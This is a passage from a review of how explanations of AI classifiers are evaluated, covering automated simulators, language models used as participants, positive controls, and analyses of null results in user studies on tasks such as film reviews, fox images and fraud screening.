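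Chen and colleagues also had to adjust the furniture study before people could do it. In pilot studies, people struggled when an item had three or more measurements, so the final version had two. The researchers also shortened the instructions' explanation of the importance scores, because several participants had misread a more detailed version as advice to answer that the price would rise whenever the score for length was positive. Simulators don't read instructions, so their scores could not have revealed either problem.

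### Students that lose the explanation before the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by giving the simulator explanations only during training. A "teacher" model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a "student" model learns to imitate it from example reviews and the teacher's outputs. Some students also get an explanation of each training example, made by an explanation method that highlights the 10% of words it rates most important. All the students then predict the teacher's outputs for new reviews without explanations. The value of the explanations is how much more accurate the students trained with them are than the students trained without them.

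The researchers tried two ways of teaching a student model from highlighted words. In the first, training penalises the student if its attention weights, which set how much each word counts, differ from the highlights. In the second, the student has to predict both the highlights and the teacher's output.

With automation, Pruthi and colleagues could train student models on thousands of examples, far more than people could study in an experiment. They could also compare seven explanation methods and two kinds of fake explanation. One kind highlighted random words. The other was a code like the one described earlier, in which the position of the highlighted words reveals the output.

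The table shows how often students matched the teacher. The BERT student, a language model of the same type as the teacher, learned from 1,000 examples in the first way. The LSTM student, a simpler network, learned from 4,000 examples in the second way. "Attention" highlights the words with the largest attention weights in the teacher. The last column comes from a small study with people, which used a harder set of reviews.

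| Highlighted words | BERT student | LSTM student | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% | – |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Code for the output | 82.8% | 77.4% | – |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% | 68.0% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% | 69.0% |

Anyone who could see the code during the test would score 100%. The code was harmful to the BERT student, which could not see it during the test. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their method resists such tricks, and most of their results support this.

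The LSTM student is an exception. Compared with no explanation, the code raised its accuracy by 6.3 points, random words by 4.7 and attention by 7. Attention therefore gained only 2.3 points over random words. Having to predict highlights of any kind may have improved this student's training. Studies with simulators can therefore need placebo explanations for the same reason that studies with people do.

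Different student models mostly ranked the explanation methods similarly. The average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.95 for one kind of student trained with different settings. But agreement between student models does not show that people would rank the methods the same way.

Pruthi and colleagues checked this with 30 online workers in three groups. Each worker studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the teacher's output for 20 new ones, half of which the teacher had misclassified. People did best when the explanations were random words, but none of the differences was significant, and the study had no group without explanations.

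The p-value of 0.14 for attention against random words implies a confidence interval from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about two. The BERT student gained 3.3 points from the same change. People probably did not benefit more than the student did, but with only about ten people per group, the study provides little evidence on whether they benefited at all.

### Language models as participants

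A simulator trained from scratch learns only from the study's examples. With a large language model, researchers can instead provide written instructions and a few example cases, then ask it questions as they would a human participant. ConSim uses language models this way to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers.

In each experiment, the simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. Its score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly. The researchers choose the texts so that the classifier is wrong about half of them.

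Scores from different datasets or classifiers are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues rank the explanation methods within each experimental set-up and count how often each method ranks above each of the others. In the main experiments, which used the language model GPT-4o-mini, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, and two older mathematical techniques ranked below giving no explanation.

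Poché and colleagues say that language models do not replace studies with people, but give approximate results that can motivate investment in such studies. To support the approximation, they cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which conclusions from language models tended to correlate with those from people. That correlation may not hold in other experiments, particularly if the language model has more information about the subject than the participants would.

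### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In September 2026, Poché and mostly new colleagues published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using four newer language models and 50 random selections of texts instead of five. The ranking of methods broadly matched the original, but they also found that the simulators could score well without using the explanations.

When the simulators could see the names of the classes, such as "dentist" and "surgeon", explanations had little effect on their scores. Three of the four simulators did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with them. In one comparison, a simulator had to tell biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method described the dentist class with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a concept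 that counted against that class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with each method.

Some simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets with only the task description and the class names. They had seen no explanations and none of the classifier's outputs. Because half of the outputs are errors, the score is:

score = (share of correct outputs matched + share of errors matched) ÷ 2

A simulator that always gives the true label therefore scores only 0.5. To score 0.7, the two shares must add up to 1.4. The share of correct outputs matched cannot exceed 1, so the simulator must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

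The simulator had no information about this classifier, so it must have reached the same wrong answers independently. Perhaps both models confuse similar occupations in the same way, or some of the "true" labels are doubtful. Balancing errors and correct outputs does not remove errors that two language models share. A person who doesn't share those errors would start from a lower baseline and could gain more from an explanation.

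The replication's shortcut hypothesis is that the simulators mostly answer the classification question themselves, and that explanations change few of their answers. Several results are consistent with this. On IMDB film reviews, simulators gave the true label nearly every time, with or without explanations, so the score was about 0.5 whatever the explanation contained. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own. Explicitly telling simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

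These results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may simply have contained little of use.

### Hiding the class names

ConSim includes a version meant to prevent this shortcut. It replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so a simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography must also work out which label stands for surgeons.

An explanation can reveal which class an anonymous label stands for. In this version, the fake explanation mentioned earlier, which only names the class, beat every real method. It linked Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator could classify each biography itself and write "Class_0" for the surgeons. Hiding the class names in the explanation as well would not fully solve the problem, because a phrase like "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" also identifies the class.

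This weakens the ranking of the real methods too. Most of the visible differences between them appeared when the class names were hidden, so some methods may have ranked higher mainly because their concepts made the names easier to guess. A human participant could use the same clue, so the problem comes from the test as well as from the simulators.

The replication recommends including more of the classifier's errors, adding a fake explanation that only leaks the class names, and using tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge. It also recommends running several simulators, preferring better ones, reporting each one's results separately, and using enough random selections to estimate effect sizes reliably.

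The experiments tested only language models with up to 15 billion parameters, answering without a reasoning step, on tasks they had probably seen in training. Larger models might be better at imitating a weaker classifier when asked to. They would also know more about the subject, which could make the shortcut stronger.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also reviews several counterfactual tests of language models' explanations of their own behaviour. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models' explanations did not consistently match what the models did with altered inputs. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped more in tasks requiring a skill than in tasks requiring knowledge. In two papers from 2026, Hong and Roth found that a model's written reasoning helped with prediction much more than a description of which words had mattered. A language model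 making the predictions in such a test may still answer from its own knowledge, so the test needs a condition without explanations.

### Simulators built to reason like people

A trained simulator learns whatever patterns improve its answers, while people use a few simple strategies and make predictable mistakes. Some researchers have therefore tried to build people's strategies into the simulator.

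Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models*, based an automatic score on one such strategy. Their participants saw a picture, a question about it and a heatmap, and judged whether a model would answer the question correctly. They tended to expect a correct answer when the heatmap marked the relevant part of the picture. The score is high if heatmaps mark relevant regions more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

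The standard heatmaps marked relevant regions about equally often in both cases, which explains why they did not help. People were right 56.9% of the time with them and 57.2% without. Ray and colleagues then designed a second heatmap that marked regions where the model was likely to go wrong. With both maps, people were right about 60% of the time.

They report a correlation above 0.97 between the automatic score and people's accuracy. But they calculated it across subsets of cases that they had selected to differ in how well people did, which tends to produce a strong correlation. The agreement is weaker when whole displays are compared. Two displays that used the new heatmap had automatic scores of 2.54 and 4.37, but people's accuracy with them was 60.0% and 60.1%.

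Ray and colleagues also show how to game the score with a fake heatmap. It marked the centre of the picture when a separate program predicted that the model would be right, and random places otherwise. It scored 14.51, against 3.87 for the best real heatmap of the model's attention. Such a map might help people judge whether an answer is right, but it would not show how the model reached it.

*CoAX* (2026) models several strategies. The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five facts about an item, and then wrote a program for each strategy they heard. Some students remembered earlier items with similar values. Others added up the scores for and against each output. The programs store past items in a simulated memory, where recent items and items similar to the current one count for more:

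weight of a remembered item = e^(−α × difference from the current item) ÷ (time since it appeared)^0.5

The number α controls how much similarity matters. Items that have faded too far drop out of memory. The program predicts the output with the most weight. For each of the 335 people in the main experiment, the researchers chose the strategy and settings that best matched that person's answers. They then created virtual participants with the same mix of strategies and settings.

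The virtual participants' average accuracies correlated almost perfectly with those of the real participants (r = 0.988). But the model's parameters came from the same real participants' answers. The correlation therefore shows that the model can reproduce this experiment, which a poor model could not do, but not that it can predict the results of a new one.

The researchers also compared CoAX with ordinary machine-learning models. CoAX assigned a higher probability to people's actual answers in all three conditions. They also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises models with more adjustable settings; lower values are better. CoAX's BIC was slightly better than the best alternative's when people saw no explanations (26.0 against 26.7) and when they saw unsigned importance scores (25.8 against 27.0). When the scores showed which output each fact favoured, CoAX was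 worse than two of the three alternatives (25.7 against 21.3 and 22.3), so its extra detail about human reasoning did not justify the extra complexity in that condition.

CoAX can simulate experiments that would be expensive to run with people. In one, 100 virtual participants per condition were given one to nine facts per item. Adding facts made their predictions worse when they had no explanations and better when they had signed scores. The simulation assumes that people given nine facts would use the same strategies as those who had five, which might not be true. The researchers describe such results as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still require real users.

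### What a simulator's failure or success implies

If a simulator does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation may lack the necessary information, or the simulator may have been unable to learn how to use it. For the furniture task, Chen and colleagues' main simulator reached 92.9% with LIME after only four training questions. Another type of simulator scored 48% after 16 questions, about chance level, and 99.6% after 64. A researcher who had stopped at 16 with that simulator would have dropped LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

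The same thing happened in the data-error task when Chen and colleagues changed how the simulator combined information from 100 cases, without changing the explanations. Its accuracy with SHAP fell from 99.8% to 57.9%, about what it was with no explanation, but recovered to 99.5% with four and a half times as much training data. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, the same human-written highlights raised a student model's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with one way of learning from them, but left it at 75.2% with the other.

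People can also do better than a simulator because they bring ideas of their own. In *CoAX*, the ordinary machine-learning models were less accurate than people when given signed scores, possibly because ten practice examples were too few for them to learn that the scores should be added up. Without explanations, two of the three models were more accurate than people. A study that used either of those two as its simulator would have underestimated the explanation's benefit, because the simulator was more accurate than people without the explanation and less accurate with it.

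A failure is more convincing if several types of simulator fail despite plenty of training data and the same simulators succeed with an explanation known to contain the answer. Even then, the result applies only to information that a program can extract from the display. An expert might recognise what a highlighted region means from knowledge that is not in the training data.

A language-model simulator may already be able to answer without the explanation, as with the IMDB film reviews. In that case, a lack of improvement is little evidence about what the explanation contains, because a participant who knew less about the subject might have learned something from it.

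A simulator's success shows that the display contains useful information, provided that the information is about the model and is not just a leaked answer. People may still not notice the information, understand it or make the effort to use it. In the data-error task, the simulator was right every time with SHAP, while people were right only 67.4% of the time. With LIME, the simulator reached 75.9%, almost nine points higher than with no explanation, but people stayed at 48.0%, about chance.

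When researchers use a simulator to screen explanations before a user study, wrongly rejecting an explanation is a more serious mistake than wrongly approving one. The study can correct a wrong approval, although this takes up some participants' time. But participants will never see a wrongly rejected explanation, so nobody will find out that it would have helped.

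## Telling a useless explanation from an insensitive study

A laboratory can check a virus test by running it on a sample known to contain the virus. If the result is negative, the test is at fault. Researchers can check a user study in the same way by adding a positive control, an extra group that receives an explanation known to contain the answer.

Suppose people with the positive control do much better than people in the AI-only condition, but people with the explanation under test do not. This shows that the study can detect a useful explanation, so the null result is real evidence against the one under test. If the positive control makes no difference either, the null result is almost no evidence about the explanation, because either the study can't detect a benefit or the participants don't use explanations at all.

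Researchers can also make an explanation worse on purpose. If performance drops, people were using the explanation. If performance stays the same, people may have ignored it, the measure may be too coarse, or the original may have contained nothing useful. Müller's finding that the choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect on people's performance is ambiguous in the same way.

### A correct explanation that one measure missed

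Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, came close to running a positive control. Participants saw hotel reviews that models had to classify as genuine or fake. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then edited the text to make the model less confident without changing the experience described. They saw the model's new output as they typed. After every two practice reviews with highlighted words, they did one test review without highlights.

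One of the models simply adds up a weight for each word. Its highlights showed those weights, so they were certainly correct.

| | No explanation | Word weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs predicted correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Average fall in confidence, practice | 8.0 points | 21.3 points |
| Average fall in confidence, test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Outputs reversed by editing, practice | 8.2% | 36.7% |
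| Outputs reversed by editing, test | 15.0% | 16.0% |

If Arora and colleagues had measured only forward simulation, they would have found a null result for a correct explanation of a simple model. The editing task showed that people had learned something from the explanation, though much of their advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed.

The researchers also tested explanations of BERT, a more complex language model. In the test, LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help people lower BERT's confidence, but word weights and lists of cue words from a simple model trained to imitate BERT did. The editing task could therefore detect a useful explanation of BERT, which makes the null results for LIME and Integrated Gradients more informative. Inattention probably does not explain those results, because more than 40% of all edits were to highlighted words. However, the successful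 explanation described how the model behaved in general, while LIME and Integrated Gradients explained one review at a time, so the methods differed in more than quality.

Even an explanation written to be informative may have only a small effect. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people's test choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebos. If an automatic method conveyed half as much as the informative explanations, a study of the same size would probably miss its benefit.

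### Making the explanation worse in steps

Baer and colleagues' 2026 experiment is the clearest test of explanation quality because the researchers built the heatmaps themselves and changed only their position. Even a perfect heatmap showed only where to look on the curve, so participants still had to work out what to look for. They had 20 practice questions with feedback before the test.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Test accuracy | People who could name the AI's rule |
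|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, so people were using the heatmaps and the study could detect a large loss of quality. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy fell by similar amounts in the first two steps (6.6 and 8.1 points) and was then almost at the level of guessing, so a steady decline that stops at that level would look much the same.

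Even perfect heatmaps may do little for some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Better heatmaps seem to have increased the number of people who learned the task, instead of helping everyone a little. An average score hides this pattern, so researchers who expect it could compare how many people in each group master the task.

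When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting, so they apparently never considered the curve. Participants' ratings of their own understanding would not have revealed the problem. In the group with the worst heatmaps, whose accuracy was close to guessing, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps.

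### Bad maps beside good predictions

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) degraded some of the explanations in a decision task where 1,058 online participants estimated people's ages from photographs. All the predictions came from the same model. Some saliency maps came from that model, some came from a model trained to rely on misleading backgrounds, and some were random patches around the edge of the picture.

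| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the misled model's map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |

The prediction reduced the average error by 1.6 years, so the study could detect help of that size. None of the maps made a significant further difference. Chu and colleagues calculated that they had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups, but they seem to have treated each person's ten guesses as independent. If the same person's guesses had a correlation of 0.1, the chance would be about 70%.

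The data from this experiment can't show that the quality of a saliency map doesn't matter, although people often cite it as evidence of that. The three kinds of map ranked in the expected order. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the model's own maps could have been from 1.4 years better than random ones to no better at all. Compared with the prediction alone, they could have reduced the error by up to 1.2 years or increased it by up to 0.4.

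Bad maps did not significantly reduce people's trust in the predictions either, but people had little reason to trust them less. Participants who saw random maps got predictions as good as everyone else's, so they would have gained nothing by rejecting a prediction because of its map. Some participants noticed that the maps were bad and reasoned this way. One wrote that the model had done badly at recognising faces, but that its ages sounded mostly right.

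Other groups worked without predictions. Saliency maps alone had little effect on their accuracy, but a short written guide reduced the average error by 1.2 years compared with no help. The guide, which the researchers compiled from 200 saliency maps, told people to look at the area around the eyes and at lines anywhere on the face, and then at the mouth and nose. The maps apparently contained useful information that people could not easily extract one picture at a time. The guide's benefit also casts some doubt on Müller's view that people already know where to look on a face. However, nobody saw the guide together with a prediction, so it may add nothing when people already have one.

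### Images with a known bias

With real photographs, researchers rarely know exactly what a classifier has learned, so they can't be sure what a good explanation should reveal. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this problem by generating pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. Leg position defined the species. The researchers also made colour and block shape differ between the species, then changed one attribute at a time to measure its influence on the trained classifier.

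Participants had to say which of five attributes mattered to the classifier. Instead of an explanation, the comparison group saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output and its certainty. In a test of the grid alone before the main study, only 49% of people noticed that colour mattered, so a better tool could have improved on that result.

In the main study, one group saw counterfactuals, which were pictures altered gradually until the classifier changed its output. Another group saw concept-based explanations, which highlighted regions of example pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

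| Attribute | Did it matter? | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the counterfactuals and the grid (p = 0.44). But the counterfactuals significantly improved accuracy on leg position and colour, and significantly reduced it on the background. The researchers had not planned these separate comparisons, although they corrected for the number of tests.

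The harm could also be traced to the counterfactuals, which changed the background very slightly along with everything else. Twenty-one people mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. A designer could fix this, whereas the overall null result would only have suggested giving up on the method.

People with concept-based explanations did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the measure could detect an explanation's effect. Many participants expected the explanation to highlight the whole of a relevant feature every time. Colour, shape and posture occupy the same part of the picture, so participants could not tell from the highlighting which one mattered.

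Exclusions may have favoured both explanation methods. After reading people's written answers, the researchers removed 9 of the 80 participants in the grid group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group, partly for misunderstanding the task.

### Three accounts of the null results

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most explanations fail because they do not let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI says where Einstein was born and highlights a passage that states his birthplace, people can check the answer, provided the source is reliable. Highlighted phrases in a film review do not let them check whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may praise the special effects and still dislike the film.

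Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier studies. They look for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The earlier studies found it in all five cases where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. Of the other 24 cases, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but people in those cases also achieved it when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

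Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, however, and they required more than a benefit over the AI-only condition. They count the food experiment as a failure, for instance, even though explanations raised accuracy by six points. They also limit their claim to decisions about individual cases, and think explanations may be more useful for debugging or auditing a model.

If explanations help by letting people check the AI's answer, then an explanation that makes checking easier will produce complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Larger samples and more faithful saliency maps will not. One proposed test uses a maze with three exits, where the AI recommends the exit with the shortest route. Showing only the route to that exit should not help, because people can't tell whether another exit has a shorter one. Showing the shortest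 route to each exit should help, because people can compare them.

Others think that most of the studies are too poor to judge the methods by. In their review of 607 papers, Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies also lacked reproducibility and a discussion of their limitations, and were far removed from real users and uses. They claim only that nobody knows how valuable explanations are. On this view, many published designs would fail a positive control, and careful replications would often give different results, in either direction. The forward simulation result by Arora and colleagues fits the first prediction. But better methods would not necessarily reveal hidden benefits. In Haag's meta-analysis, the studies with the lowest risk of bias found the smallest advantage for explanations over AI-only support.

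Researchers may also be testing general-purpose explanations on tasks they were not designed for. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect problems. Suppose a model must predict a quantity from two inputs, A and B, where B is unrelated to the quantity and A equals the quantity minus B. The best model adds A and B with equal weight. Explanation methods such as LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can then mark B as important, although B alone reveals nothing about the quantity.

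A model that uses blood pressure to detect a disease may need the patient's age to judge whether the blood pressure is unusually high, even if the disease is unrelated to age. A doctor who sees "age" in the explanation could wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk, or that the model is faulty. Reading the explanation more carefully would not help. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the question an explanation should answer before they design a method to produce it.

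If weak results come from a mismatch between the explanation and the task, the same explanation should help with one task and fail with another under the same study design, and explanations made for a specific task should outperform general ones. The results of Colin and colleagues' three image tasks fit the first prediction. So do those of Chen and colleagues' furniture and data-error experiments, in which LIME and SHAP each helped people with one task but not the other.

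Each of these accounts can be true of different studies. To find out which applies to a particular decision, researchers could test three explanations on similar participants: a general-purpose one, one designed for the decision that doesn't let people check the AI's answer, and one designed for the decision that does. The study would need to be large enough to detect a modest difference. If only the last explanation helps, Fok and Weld are right about that decision. If both of the specially designed explanations help but the general-purpose one doesn't, the problem was a mismatch between the explanation and the decision. If all three help, the earlier null results probably came from poor studies.

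### Six questions to ask about a null result

1. Did the explanation contain the information that the task required? A simulator can help to answer this, as can a calculation of what the explanation adds to people's own decisions.
2. Did people notice it? Reading times and edits to highlighted words are better evidence than ratings.
3. Did people understand it? Researchers can ask what the explanation means, or test whether the same people can use it on an easier problem.
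4. Was there room to improve? This depends on how well people do without the explanation and how well anyone could do.
5. Could the sample detect a gain large enough to matter? The confidence interval shows which gains remain possible.
6. Did the outcome measure what matters to the user?

For the fourth question, *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends a calculation that doesn't involve the explanation. It compares the best decisions possible with full information about each case to the best decisions possible knowing only how common each outcome is. If the difference is small, no explanation can improve decisions much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes two other situations that may leave no room for improvement. Participants can solve the problem themselves, or the model is right so often that participants can do well by always trusting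 it. In their chess study, Shymanski and colleagues add that skilled players may find an explanation obvious while beginners find it too hard, so only the players in between can benefit.

The last three questions are about the study. If the answer to any of them is no, the null result is weak evidence against the explanation. If all three answers are yes, the explanation probably didn't help, and the answers to the first three questions can show why.

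### The fox result

In Colin and colleagues' study, saliency maps did not help people predict how a classifier would label two kinds of fox. The maps may have lacked the necessary information, since they showed which parts of an image affected the classifier's output but not which features in those parts mattered. The researchers did not measure whether participants examined the maps. But similar participants used the same kinds of map successfully in the husky and wolf task, so the participants in the fox task could probably read them.

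The main doubt is that the fox problem may have been too hard to learn from 15 examples, with or without maps. People without explanations correctly predicted 58.8% of the outputs in the first round, 62.2% in the second and 58.8% in the third, so they did no better after 15 examples than after five. On the leaves, by contrast, people without explanations improved from 70.1% to 78.6%.

A low starting point does not rule out a benefit. People without explanations started even lower on the huskies and wolves, where GradCAM maps helped a lot, although the rule there was a simple one about the background. The 2025 repeat by Geng and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because the original experiment may have been too hard to show a benefit and the repeat, in which people did well without explanations, may have been too easy.

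The sample was large enough to show that a useful benefit from GradCAM was unlikely under these conditions, but not large enough to rule out a benefit of several points from plain gradient maps. The outcome measure may also have missed some learning, because participants could have learned which features affected the classifier without being able to predict its output, as the hotel-review participants did.

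The fox result is therefore good evidence that a few minutes with these maps did not help much, but poor evidence for the explanation Colin and colleagues prefer, that the maps lacked the right information. A positive control could test this. Researchers could train a classifier to tell two similar imaginary animals apart by a known detail, such as ear shape, then describe the rule in words to one group and show the maps to another. If the first group did well and the second did not, the problem would be the maps. If both groups stayed near 60%, the task would be too hard.

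### The fraud result

Some of the questions are easier to answer for the second fraud study. It measured money and time, the outcomes the retailer cared about. The analysts noticed the explanations, since two of the three methods slowed them down, and they rated the placebos lower than the real explanations. In interviews, they said the explanations helped them find the parts of a payment to focus on. Nobody tested whether they understood the scores correctly.

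The analysts also had room to improve. With the model's score alone, they caught only about half of the frauds, and their errors cost 8.9% of possible revenue. Perfect decisions would have cost nothing, while approving every payment would have cost about 13% if all payments had the same value. We don't know how close to perfect anyone could get, because these were the payments the model was least certain about.

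It is less clear whether the explanations contained anything the analysts needed. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model used the same signals as the analysts. If so, a list of those signals would tell the analysts little. The analysts wanted to know how the highlighted details compared with past decisions, and suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen to help them find the relevant details faster. This supports the idea that the explanations did not fit the job. Fok and Weld's account also fits, since a list of suspicious details can't confirm that a payment is fraudulent, as a call to the customer might.

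The sample leaves the most doubt. The results make a large gain in accuracy unlikely for these three analysts, but the sample included few frauds. The analysts caught 49.3% of the frauds with the score alone and 29.9% when the explanation was a placebo made of irrelevant details. A rough calculation gives p = 0.01 for this difference, before any correction for the many comparisons in the study. The placebos may have distracted the analysts, or, because the placebos came last, the analysts may have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on.

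The study could detect the effect of the model's score on speed and accuracy, but it had no explanation that was known to be useful. Researchers could add one by asking a senior analyst who knows the outcome of each payment to point out the most revealing detail, without saying whether the payment was fraudulent. If the analysts caught more fraud with these notes, the null result would count more heavily against LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. If they did not, even the best choice of details might not help with these payments.
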